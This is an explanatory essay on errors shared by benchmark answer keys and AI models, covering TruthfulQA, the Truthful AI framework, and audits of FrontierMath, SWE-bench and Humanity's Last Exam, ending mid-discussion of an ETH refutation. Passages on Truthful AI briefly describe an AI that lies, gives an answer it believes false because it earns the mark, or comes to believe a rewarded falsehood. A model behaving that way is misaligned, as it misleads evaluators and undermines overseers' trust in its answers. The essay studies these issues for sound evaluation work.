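# Finding errors that evaluators do not know are errors

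## Why an answer key cannot reveal its authors' own mistakes

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. The evaluators, who may be people or institutions, write the questions and an answer key, which lists the answers that count as correct. The system is usually a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next and then adjusted by its developers to answer questions. The evaluators give the model every question, compare its replies with the key and report the share that match. Developers publish this share as the model's score, and public leaderboards rank models by it.

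Grading compares the model's answer with the evaluators' answers, without rechecking the facts. In a multiple-choice test, a program checks whether the model picked the option marked correct in the answer key. For free-form replies, a person or a second model judges whether the reply means the same as an accepted answer. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, lists accepted and rejected answers for each question. *CHORD* (2026), a paper on detecting false output, counts a reply to a TruthfulQA question as truthful if it agrees in meaning with an accepted answer and matches no rejected one.

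Marking a model against an answer key does no harm while the key is right, because the model gains a mark for a true answer and loses one for a false answer. But auditors keep finding mistakes in the keys of real benchmarks. A key error is an item on which the key is wrong, whatever the model answers. If the model gives the true answer to such an item, it loses a mark it deserved, but the evaluators have a record of the disagreement that somebody might look into. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) gives an example from a set of factual questions whose key still lists Ollanta Humala, who held office from 2011 to 2016, as the current president of Peru. A model with up-to-date knowledge fails that item, and anyone who reads the failure can see that the key is out of date.

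The remaining possibility is that the key and the model are both wrong. If their answers differ, there is still a disagreement to look into, but if they match, grading marks the model's answer correct. This is a shared error, meaning a false claim that both the evaluators and the model accept.

### A thousand questions

In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 questions, the answer key is wrong on 50. A model gives the true answer to 855 of the other 950. On the 50 questions with wrong keys, it repeats the key's error 40 times, gives the true answer 8 times and makes a different mistake twice.

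| | Questions | Marked correct | Actually true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key right, model right | 855 | 855 | 855 |
| Key right, model wrong | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Key wrong, model repeats its error | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Key wrong, model gives the truth | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Key wrong, model makes another mistake | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 895 | 863 |

The measured score is 89.5% and the true score is 86.3%. The 3.2-point gap is the number of repeated errors minus the number of unrewarded truths, divided by the number of questions, or (40 − 8) / 1,000. If there happen to be as many repeated errors as unrewarded truths, the measured score is exactly right even when the key contains many mistakes.

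Suppose an evaluator re-examines every disagreement between the model and the key and never errs. The 105 disagreements (95 + 8 + 2) contain 10 key errors, so this check can find at most 10 of the 50. The other 40 are among the 895 answers where the model and the key agree, which nobody had a reason to check. Correcting the 10 makes the measurement less accurate, because it removes the key errors that lowered the model's score and leaves all 40 that raised it. The model now gets credit for the 8 correct answers that the key had marked wrong, so its score rises to 90.3% and the gap to its true score widens from 3.2 points to 4.0.

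Suppose a second model gives the same answers as the first on the 950 good items but gives the true answer on all 50 bad ones. Its true score is 90.5%, but its measured score is 85.5%. Anyone choosing by the benchmark would prefer the first model, whose measured score is 4 points higher although its true score is 4.2 points lower, and training the second model against the key would make it more like the first. Unlike the first model, the second can help find all 50 key errors, because they are all among its 145 disagreements with the key. But somebody has to treat those disagreements as possible faults in the key, not just in the model.

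This example depends on the assumption that the model repeats the key's error on 40 of the 50 items where the key is wrong. A model guessing blindly among four options would choose the key's wrong option only about 12 or 13 times. Shared errors would be a minor problem if models erred independently of people, but there is good reason to think they do not.

### Imitative falsehoods and TruthfulQA

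Language models learn from what people write, some of which is false. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) distinguish two reasons a model may say something untrue. The first is that it has learned its training text badly. When asked for 1241 × 123, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14812 instead of 152,643, which is not a mistake it learned from many people making it. The second is that the model has learned its training text well, and the text contains the falsehood. They call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that has high likelihood on the training text. More training and larger models should reduce arithmetic errors, but they should also improve imitation and so, other things equal, make imitative falsehoods more frequent.

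To test this, the three authors wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. They began with questions that they thought some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and threw out those it consistently got right, which left 437. They used what they had learned to write 380 more without trying them on the model. They took the true reference answers from Wikipedia or another listed source. For the false ones, they also searched the internet for common misconceptions, superstitions and conspiracy theories. For example, one rejected answer places Walt Disney's body under a theme-park ride.

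The best model in 2021 gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, against 94% for a human participant. Within each family of models, the largest was generally less truthful than the smaller ones. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 said that you smash a mirror, while the largest said that you get seven years of bad luck. Part of this pattern could have been an artefact, since the researchers had selected questions that GPT-3 got wrong. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia ("Where did chocolate chip cookies originate?" in place of fortune cookies), and larger models did better on these controls. Rewording the original questions barely changed the scores. A separate family of models, which had not been used to select the questions, also became less truthful with size. These results are fair evidence that the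 models were imitating human misconceptions, although the researchers acknowledge that subtler weaknesses are hard to rule out.

Those scores are now out of date. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the benchmark's authors, reported that the highest-scoring models were now often the most capable ones, and that scores no longer fell with size, even for models without the later training that targets truthfulness. The post also noted that developers may use TruthfulQA, or questions like it, as a target in that training.

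Lin and colleagues recruited two outside researchers to check their answer key. One saw 100 questions, each with a true and a false reference answer, and disagreed with the key on 7. The other answered 250 questions with internet access, at a suggested two minutes each, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of these answers false. They attributed some of these discrepancies to haste, revised 43 questions, and estimated that people who had read the instructions would dispute 2 to 6% of their evaluations. This was more checking than many benchmarks get, but it estimates how often people disagree with the key, not how often the key is wrong. The human score of 94% likewise measures how often one person with internet access agreed with three authors who had used much the same web. If all four shared a false belief, an answer that repeated it would have been counted as truthful.

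Later papers found many faults in the answer key. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) examines items on which a Llama model's replies differed from the key. It cites research that disputes the key's claim that there is no strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial for children's development. Another question asks where in Asia "weed" is legal, and the accepted answer is that recreational use is illegal in all Asian countries. However, the question doesn't specify recreational use, and Thailand decriminalised cannabis for a time after the benchmark appeared. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) describes a larger revision. The researchers noticed that many apparently correct model replies were missing from the accepted answers, so they rechecked all 817 questions against sources such as government agencies and updated 238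 entries, or 29% of the benchmark. This does not mean that 29% of the answers were false, since the sample entry printed in the paper only adds more cities that get more rain than Seattle.

In both cases, the search began when a model's answer differed from the key. This method works, and it finds 10 errors out of 50.

Other critics attacked the format. In the original multiple-choice version, a test-taker could often answer correctly by picking the odd one out, without knowing the subject, so the authors issued a version that offers one true and one false answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) then showed that a simple classifier can label those answers true or false with 68.9% accuracy, against 50% by chance, without seeing a question. The classifier uses six surface features, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. According to the paper's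 project page, a quarter of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. This is roughly what one would expect when the people writing the answers are debunking false claims.

Somebody must recognize that a belief is false before anyone can debunk it. To write a TruthfulQA item, the authors needed a popular answer, a better answer, and a source that supported the better one. If the authors also believed a misconception and Wikipedia repeated it, the misconception would either be missing from TruthfulQA or be listed as an accepted answer. So a model could score 100% on TruthfulQA and still hold every false belief that its evaluators hold.

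Imitation is not limited to errors that evaluators recognise. If a model picks up falsehoods because its training text repeats them, it should most reliably pick up those that nobody contradicts. Many pages explain that the mirror superstition is a superstition, and later training can teach a model to agree with those pages. When textbooks, encyclopaedias and graders all share an error, there is little or no correct text for later training to favour. TruthfulQA gives evidence that models imitate falsehoods, but it cannot measure how many unrecognised errors they have picked up along with the recognised ones.

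### The "ground truth process" of *Truthful AI*

Owain Evans co-wrote TruthfulQA and, in the same year, *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a longer work on what should replace a fixed answer key. *Truthful AI* argues that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false where it was feasible for an AI system to recognise this. Judging them takes two steps. A "ground truth process" decides whether the statement is unacceptably likely to be false. A second step decides whether the system should have known better, often by comparing its statement with what other AI systems would have said.

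The ground truth process could be a panel of experts, a decentralised crowd like Wikipedia's editors, a prediction market, or a set of AI systems working with people. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that any of these will sometimes be wrong, and they include two precautions that an ordinary answer key lacks. The first is to let systems dissent if they hedge. For example, a system could say that the Earth seems flat to it, but that most people and almost every scientist disagree. A normal benchmark gives a reply like that zero, even when the dissenter is right. The second precaution is to mark many judgements as provisional and keep re-evaluating them, even if no system repeats the statements being judged, so that an early mistake does not permanently deter systems from saying something true. If a penalised statement later turns out to be true, the evaluators could reverse the penalty.

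Both precautions help most when someone is already objecting. Full investigations are expensive, so Evans and colleagues suggest using a cheap procedure to predict what the full one would conclude, and reserving the full one mainly for cases where the prediction is uncertain or someone will pay for it. A shared error is likely to pass the cheap procedure with high confidence and so never reach the full one. The negligence step also deliberately lets it through, because Evans and colleagues think it unfair to penalise a system for a statement that all the available information supported. That is sensible when the aim is to hold developers responsible, but it leaves the false belief uncorrected.

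They propose two ways to measure whole systems. The first is the average rate of negligent falsehoods, which takes many replies to measure when falsehoods are rare. If they occur in one reply in 1,000, evaluators need at least thousands of replies. The second is an adversarial search for the inputs that lead the system to say the most severely false things. They doubt that any system could avoid every negligent falsehood under such a search. It might be achievable to require that a system which has made a mistake not lie to defend it, and that it change its mind when follow-up questions expose it to contrary evidence. For shared errors, the follow-up questions look like the useful part, since they may reveal a conflict that neither side had noticed. The search itself ranks falsehoods by the evaluators' own judgement of accuracy, so a false statement they believe will rank at the bottom.

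The hardest case is a system that understands a topic better than its evaluators do. If they penalise claims they cannot verify, users lose the benefit of that understanding. If they assume those claims are correct, the system can lie without penalty. Evans and colleagues wrote in 2021 that this was not yet a problem, because a group of human experts could outperform AI on almost all questions. That is no longer safe to assume. They suggested certifying the training method instead of individual statements, or having trusted systems judge untrusted ones. The simplest hope was that a system trained to be truthful where people can check would stay truthful where they cannot, but they called it very unclear whether that would hold. In the example of the 1,000 questions, the second model understands the 50 bad items better than its evaluators do, and the benchmark penalises it on every one.

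### Lies, hallucinations and questions without a clear answer

Several other failures look like shared errors, and they need different remedies.

Evans and colleagues define an AI's lie as a falsehood selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no pressure towards truth. They also distinguish an honest system, which asserts only what it believes, from a truthful one, which mostly avoids stating falsehoods. A model that shares an error with the answer key can be entirely honest, and a perfect lie detector would not flag it. Another model may represent the claim as false but give the accepted answer because it earns the mark. Both get the same grade, so a count of shared errors based on answers alone will include some of these cases. Evans and colleagues also warn of "strategic delusion", where training rewards both honesty and a false statement, and the system can satisfy both by coming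 to believe the falsehood. A wrong answer key rewards the false statement even though nobody intends it to.

Whether a shared error is a hallucination depends on the definition. Bang and colleagues reserve the word for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text the user supplied. By that definition, a model whose training ended in September 2023 is wrong but not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games. The same is true of a model that repeats a falsehood from its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods in general, and shows that training would produce some of these even if the training text contained no errors. Under this broader definition, a shared error can be a hallucination, but the usual advice, that a model should decline to answer when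 it has no support, does not prevent it. A model that follows this advice will avoid inventing a bookstore in Hong Kong, but it can still repeat a widely held false belief because the training text contains ample support for that belief.

Ambiguous questions produce disputes that look like errors but often aren't. For example, the statement that Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world is true if "biggest" refers to height, but false if it refers to volume. Evans and colleagues would score each reading separately and weight it by how likely a listener is to understand the statement that way. Several complaints about TruthfulQA involve this kind of ambiguity, including one about a question asking which EU countries have "big" oil reserves. Once someone defines "big", there may be no false claim left for people to share.

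Unsettled questions are harder to distinguish from shared errors. People can confidently hold opposite views on how minimum wages affect unemployment, or on how common life is in the universe, without making any obvious mistake. Nobody can show that either view is false, so neither counts as a shared error, however widely evaluators and models agree on it. The kindergarten item probably belongs here, because research that casts doubt on the key's answer is a reason to reopen the question but does not by itself prove the opposite. Evaluators and the model do share an error if they both present an open question as settled. An investigator can check whether the evidence settles the question without having to answer it.

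## What audits of benchmark answer keys have found

Errors in answer keys are common even in benchmarks that specialists wrote and other specialists reviewed. Since 2025, several groups have audited well-known benchmarks and reported faults in a quarter to more than half of the items they checked. These rates are hard to compare because the auditors chose their items differently and counted different things as faults.

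### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, built FrontierMath from original, unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), published at the launch, reports that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem and that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives the launch estimate as 7%. By 2025, the group knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, but it assumed an error rate of 10% to be conservative.

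In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags looked valid. A human review followed, and in June the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported that 135 of the 350 problems had been corrected and 12 removed, a total of 42%. The rate was similar at both levels of difficulty. Of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, 128 were faulty, as were 19 of the 50 in Tier 4, the hardest.

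The second reviewers in 2024 had checked a random subsample, which is the right way to estimate an overall error rate, so selection can't easily explain how 5% became 42%. More likely, the reviewers missed most of the errors. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. A reviewer can find the author's solution plausible without solving the problem from scratch. When an item takes that long to check, a low error rate from human review is weak evidence that the answer key is correct.

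Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that after the corrections, scores rose across the board and model rankings stayed similar. Corrections lower the score of a model that had given the key's wrong answers, so the models cannot have been repeating many of the mistakes that the review found. This is consistent with the format, because an author and a model that each make a mistake in a long calculation will rarely arrive at the same wrong integer. The similar rankings suggest that the errors had lowered the models' scores by roughly equal amounts.

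Before the audit, people mistook some of these faults for difficulty. In October 2025 Epoch AI pooled all its runs of all models and found that 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved at least once. It guessed that more runs would not raise the figure above 70%, allowed 10% for errors, and concluded that about 20% of the benchmark was probably too hard for the models of the day. Since 42% of the problems turned out to be faulty, many of those that looked too hard were probably just faulty. On the corrected version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 in June 2026.

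### Coding benchmarks

The answer key in a coding benchmark is a set of small programs, called tests, that run the model's code and check what it does. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from problems that programmers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the original report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its change satisfies tests it cannot see. To build the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had software engineers examine 1,699 candidate tasks, three per task, and kept 500.

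OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of those 500 tasks, the ones that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the tasks, was a test so narrow that it rejected working solutions. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the task description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests check the fixes for three.

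The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. It picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have unfair tests. OpenAI found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, and that is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362. Those tasks may also have faults, even though o3 solved them. Narrow tests and excessive demands make good solutions fail, but a test that lets a bad solution pass would mostly affect tasks that the model appeared to solve, and nobody re-examined those.

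OpenAI also found that a model's training data can hide a faulty task by helping the model pass it. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the description does not explicitly ask for. The model recalled in its written reasoning that Django, the web framework in question, added the parameter in version 4.1, so it had evidently been trained on the project's release notes. Although no false belief was involved, the effect on an audit is the same as with a shared error, because the faulty task no longer produces a failure to investigate.

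OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It then audited that one too, and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* sets out the procedure for the 731 public tasks:

1. An automated filter read each task's instructions, its tests and the models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. Investigator agents, built on OpenAI's coding system Codex, examined each flagged task inside its own project, where they could run the tests and study the surrounding code. This helped them separate ambiguities that a competent programmer could resolve from requirements that nobody could have inferred. After several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final judgement. This route found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
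3. In parallel, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. They first formed a judgement from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution, and only then consulted the machine's analysis. They assigned a label and a severity, and passed disagreements and doubtful cases on for further review. This route found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

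The order of work in the third step is worth copying, because a reviewer who first reads a fluent argument that a task is broken may simply agree with it, and that agreement would add little. But the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, and "not broken" was not their most common label for any of the 286. The filter may be very good, or people who know that a task has been flagged may expect to find something wrong with it. Including some of the 445 unflagged tasks without identifying them would have helped to distinguish these explanations, and would also have shown how many broken tasks the filter missed.

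The cheaper, automated agent route fell furthest short of the engineers on tests with low coverage, which check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers found this problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, making it their most common issue, while the agent route found it in 4.1%. Low coverage is the closest equivalent in coding to a shared error, because the model submits bad work and the key accepts it.

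### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions, from mathematics to the humanities, that specialists submitted. Its organizers accepted a question only if leading models failed to give its author's answer. Human reviewers then rated the submissions, but they did not have to verify the author's full explanation of the answer if that would take more than five minutes.

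Under the first rule, a question with a wrong answer key can enter the exam if the models answer it correctly, because they are marked as having failed and the question counts as hard. If the models share the author's error, the question looks easy and the organisers reject it. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, this rule would keep 105, of which 10 have wrong keys. The error rate would rise from 5% to 9.5%, and all 40 shared errors would be gone from the benchmark, though people and models would go on believing them.

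FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, noticed errors when it tested an agent on the exam's chemistry and biology questions. It then had experts evaluate the answers and their rationales, and reported that 29% of the text-only questions in those subjects, give or take 3.7 points, had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence. Phan and colleagues responded with further reviews and found an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, so much of the gap between 18% and 29% may come from how many objections it takes to call an answer wrong.

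In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a group at Alibaba, checked the whole exam. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and rationale separately, and several leading models attempted every question eight times. The group's own experts weighed both kinds of evidence and passed 668 items unchanged. Where an item looked repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, and the internal experts chose between them or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised items. The other 689 remain classified as uncertain.

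More than a quarter of the exam was usable, because some revisions changed only the rationale, which is not scored. The scores allow a rough estimate of how many items had a fault that could affect the score. On the text-only items with a revised question or answer, GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38.0 points. On all text-only items, it gained 9.95 points. If the unchanged items contributed nothing to this gain, the revised ones make up 9.95 / 38.0 of the total, or about 26%. The same calculation for the six other models in the results table gives between 24% and 29%.

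The reviewers could settle more answers in some subjects than in others. Among items that failed the first stage, they declared 37% of the mathematics answers wrong and left few undecided. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could not decide on roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in five technical fields where experts can reproduce a result. That is sensible, but it makes the audit least informative in the subjects where people have the fewest independent ways to discover a mistake.

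### Flagging items by response patterns

All these audits needed a great deal of expert time. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a less laborious first step, which uses only a record of which models got which items right. Benchmark users normally summarise a model by its average score, and *Fantastic Bugs* assumes that this one number captures ability. If it does, a model with a higher score should be more likely to get any given item right. Statistics for each item, such as the correlation between success on that item and overall score, should then fall within an expected range, and experts review the items that fall outside it.

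This made-up example has ten models, divided into the five with the highest total scores and the five with the lowest. The last column is the correlation between being in the top five and being marked correct.

| Item | Weaker five marked correct | Stronger five marked correct | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key right | 1 | 4 | +0.6 |
| Key wrong, stronger models give the truth | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
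| Key wrong, stronger models repeat the error | 1 | 4 | +0.6 |

The second item stands out because two weak models happened to give the key's wrong answer, while all the strong models were marked wrong. Across nine widely used benchmarks, experts guided by this kind of evidence confirmed that up to 84% of the flagged questions were problematic. That figure is the method's highest precision, the share of flagged questions that are actually problematic, rather than its average. A language model can also review the flagged questions first, which saves more expert time.

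A flag can be a false alarm when an item violates the assumption by measuring something other than general ability. In 2021, for instance, the larger versions of GPT-3 did worse than the small ones on TruthfulQA's mirror question. If that question had been in an ordinary trivia quiz, the statistics would have flagged its answer key even though the key was correct.

The third item in the table is the more serious problem because its numbers are identical to those of the first. If stronger models have learned a common falsehood more thoroughly, their answers match the wrong key more often, and the item looks like a good test of ability. If every model has learned it, all of them are marked correct and the item looks easy. Adding more models helps only if some of them haven't learned the falsehood.

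### Which errors reach a reviewer

| Benchmark | Auditor | How items came up for review | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | AI-assisted review, then human review | 147 of 350 problems |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | A strong model kept failing them | 82 of 138 checked, from a benchmark of 500 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | An automated filter flagged 286 | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) of 731 tasks |
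| Humanity's Last Exam | FutureHouse | Comparison with the literature, in chemistry and biology | 29% of text-only questions |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Zhai and colleagues | Expert review of every item, with model attempts | 1,143 revised and 689 uncertain, of 2,500 |

Very few of the faults in the last column are widely held false beliefs. Nobody thinks the function in the SWE-bench task has to be called "get_annotation". The engineer who wrote the test was checking one particular fix, and a better test would solve the problem without new evidence about the world. Other items are too vague to have a true answer. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the key says oganesson. Laboratories have made only five atoms of it, and theory predicts that it would be a solid. Whether the key is right depends on how one defines a noble gas and whether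 a few short-lived atoms count.

Some answers are false. One example from Zhai and colleagues concerns speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. The question is how often the second model accepts the draft if both are the same model. The key's answer was less than always, on the ground that computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles, but in theory the answer is always. HLE-Verified is more useful than the other audits for finding false claims because it labels each kind of defect separately. Of its defective answers, about 70% in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine are simply incorrect. But even these are often one author's slip, such as a wrong sign in a formula for energy, and are unlikely to be errors that everybody else believes too.

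The audits find so many mistakes that models don't share partly because most of them start with items where models disagree with the answer key. OpenAI began with tasks that o3 failed. Statistical flagging picks out items that strong models get "wrong". The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam had already discarded every question on which the models agreed with the question's author. Zhai and colleagues had an expert review every item, but they also treated models' ability to reproduce an answer as evidence for it. If the experts and the models shared a mistake in the key, the item would pass both checks and be among the 668 that the group certified as sound.

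A few shared errors may have turned up anyway. On the text-only items whose question or answer later needed revision, the models had matched the original key between 8% and 20% of the time. Some of those matches were legitimate, since a badly worded question can still have a correct answer. In the rest, a model agreed with a wrong key and an expert caught the error. The proportion is a poor guide to other benchmarks because the exam's entry rule had already removed most such cases.

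Disagreements also become scarcer as models improve. In October 2025, the best single run that Epoch AI had seen on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath solved 29% of the problems. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the corrected set, so an auditor who examines only its failures would check 13% of the problems.

One of FutureHouse's cases shows how models can come to agree with a wrong key. The question asks how long a single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment, and the key says one hour. FutureHouse read the relevant chapter of the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets the standard, and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to vials but not ampules, whose contents should be used immediately. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse found that the confusion probably came from a misleading slide from a pharmacy meeting in California,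 which may also have misled the question's author. Leading models did not answer one hour when the question entered the exam, but AI research tools that search the web now often find the slide and give that answer.

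## Choosing evidence that does not rest on the evaluators' beliefs

FutureHouse settled the ampule question by reading the official standard. Asking more pharmacists would not have settled it, because any who had learned the rule from the misleading slide would have confirmed it. Everyone who looks for shared errors faces the same choice of evidence at the start. A search produces candidates, which are widely accepted claims that some method has marked as possibly false. Each candidate then needs adjudication, a full check of whether it is true. If the adjudicators consult people who hold the belief, or a model that learned from those people, they will judge almost every candidate to be true.

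Evidence is independent of the evaluators' beliefs if it would come out the same even if everyone involved believed the opposite. A correctly calculated sum meets this standard, unlike a show of hands. Five kinds of evidence come reasonably close to meeting it.

| Evidence | What it can settle | Cost and delay | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Mathematical claims and properties of software | Hours or days with current AI, plus expert time to read the formal statement | The formal statement differs from the intended one, or the proof uses an extra assumption |
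| Direct computation | Sums, finite lists of cases, proposed counterexamples | Seconds to days, once someone has thought of the example | Software bugs, or cases too small to show the effect |
| New experiment or replication | Measurements and causal claims | Weeks to years, often expensive | It repeats the original's flawed method, or tests a narrower claim |
| Later events | Predictions with a date | Almost free, but nobody can hurry it | One outcome says little about a probability, and vague wording lets believers explain it away |
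| Original records | What a law, standard, dataset or author actually said | Minutes to weeks | The record is itself wrong, or out of date |

### Experiments, events and records

An experiment often tests something narrower than the belief in question. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. In 1984 the Australian doctor Barry Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, and his stomach lining became inflamed. This showed that the bacterium could cause inflammation, but not that it could cause ulcers. Doctors changed how they treated ulcers only after years of further trials, in which antibiotics kept ulcers from coming back. A replication that uses the same faulty instrument as the original study will agree with it, and the agreement will look like confirmation. For finding shared errors, a second method is usually more useful than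 a larger sample with the first. Forecasts of which studies will replicate take less work, but they are still opinions.

Later events are most useful for checking claims with a deadline. If a model and its evaluators both expect a regulator to approve a drug by June, anyone can check in June whether it did. Later events are a poor check on probabilities, because an evaluator who puts the chance of rain at 20% may have been right even if it rains. Only a long run of such forecasts could show that the evaluator's estimates are wrong.

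Original records show what somebody wrote, which may not be what the evaluator wants to know. The United States Pharmacopeia shows what the standard requires for a punctured ampule, but finding out how long the contents stay sterile requires a laboratory test. Records are most useful when a claim has been copied many times from a few origins. Ten websites that all took the one-hour limit from the same slide are one source, and an adjudicator who counts them as ten will confidently reach the wrong conclusion.

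### The Jacobian conjecture

All this is useful mainly because good evidence is often much easier to recognise than to find. Evaluators can verify an objection that they would never have thought of. The simplest recent case is the Jacobian conjecture, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) traces to 1884, with its present form dating from 1939.

The conjecture is about functions that take in a few numbers and return equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a function stretches space around each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the function never folds or crushes space locally. According to the conjecture, any such function can be reversed, so it never sends two different points to the same place.

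In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample that he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, which algebra software can confirm almost at once. The function sends the point (0, 0, −1/4) to (−1/4, 0, 0). It also sends (1, −3/2, 13/2), where xy is −3/2, to that point, since the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Because two different points go to the same place, the function has no inverse.

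A firm believer in the conjecture who does this arithmetic gets the same answer as a sceptic. The adjudicator still has to record exactly what the example refutes. It refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional version remains open.

The example is easy to check, but nobody found it earlier, partly because the search space is enormous. People's beliefs may also affect where they put their effort. After an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard suggested, in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that people had probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Anyone searching for shared errors can correct for this by assigning people to attack a claim whether or not they doubt it.

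Most refutations and proofs are not this easy to check. In October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%. Most of the rest are general proofs, including one of 199 pages. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn 3 of the proofs and repaired 14.

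### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was a much more heavily used claim. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names up to three switches and a position for each, and a setting of the switches obeys the rule if at least one of those named is in its named position. Solving the puzzle means determining whether any setting obeys all the rules.

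Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that an algorithm from 1985 needs only about 1.618^n. This equals 2^(0.69n), so the exponent is smaller but still proportional to n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit to such improvements. Their hypothesis, ETH, is that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles. A stronger version, SETH, is that as the puzzles' rules get longer, the best possible time gets arbitrarily close to 2^n.

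Researchers used ETH to show that other problems were hard by translating 3-SAT into them. A fast algorithm for one of these problems would then also solve 3-SAT quickly, contradicting ETH. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) put the number of these results at "hundreds if not thousands". Erik Demaine had just co-written a book on the subject, which Lance Fortnow calls "badly timed" in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

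On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted ETH, and Anthropic then published its own refutation. OpenAI's algorithm counts the solutions of a puzzle in exponential time, with an exponent of at most a constant times n log log n / √(log n), apart from smaller factors. For any c > 0, this exponent is less than cn when n is large enough. Because SETH implies ETH, refuting ETH also refutes SETH.

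*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of the method with a puzzle small enough to solve by hand. The puzzle has three switches and two rules: switch 1 or 2 must be on, and switch 2 or 3 must be on. Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, one can't find that number by counting each rule's solutions separately and multiplying.

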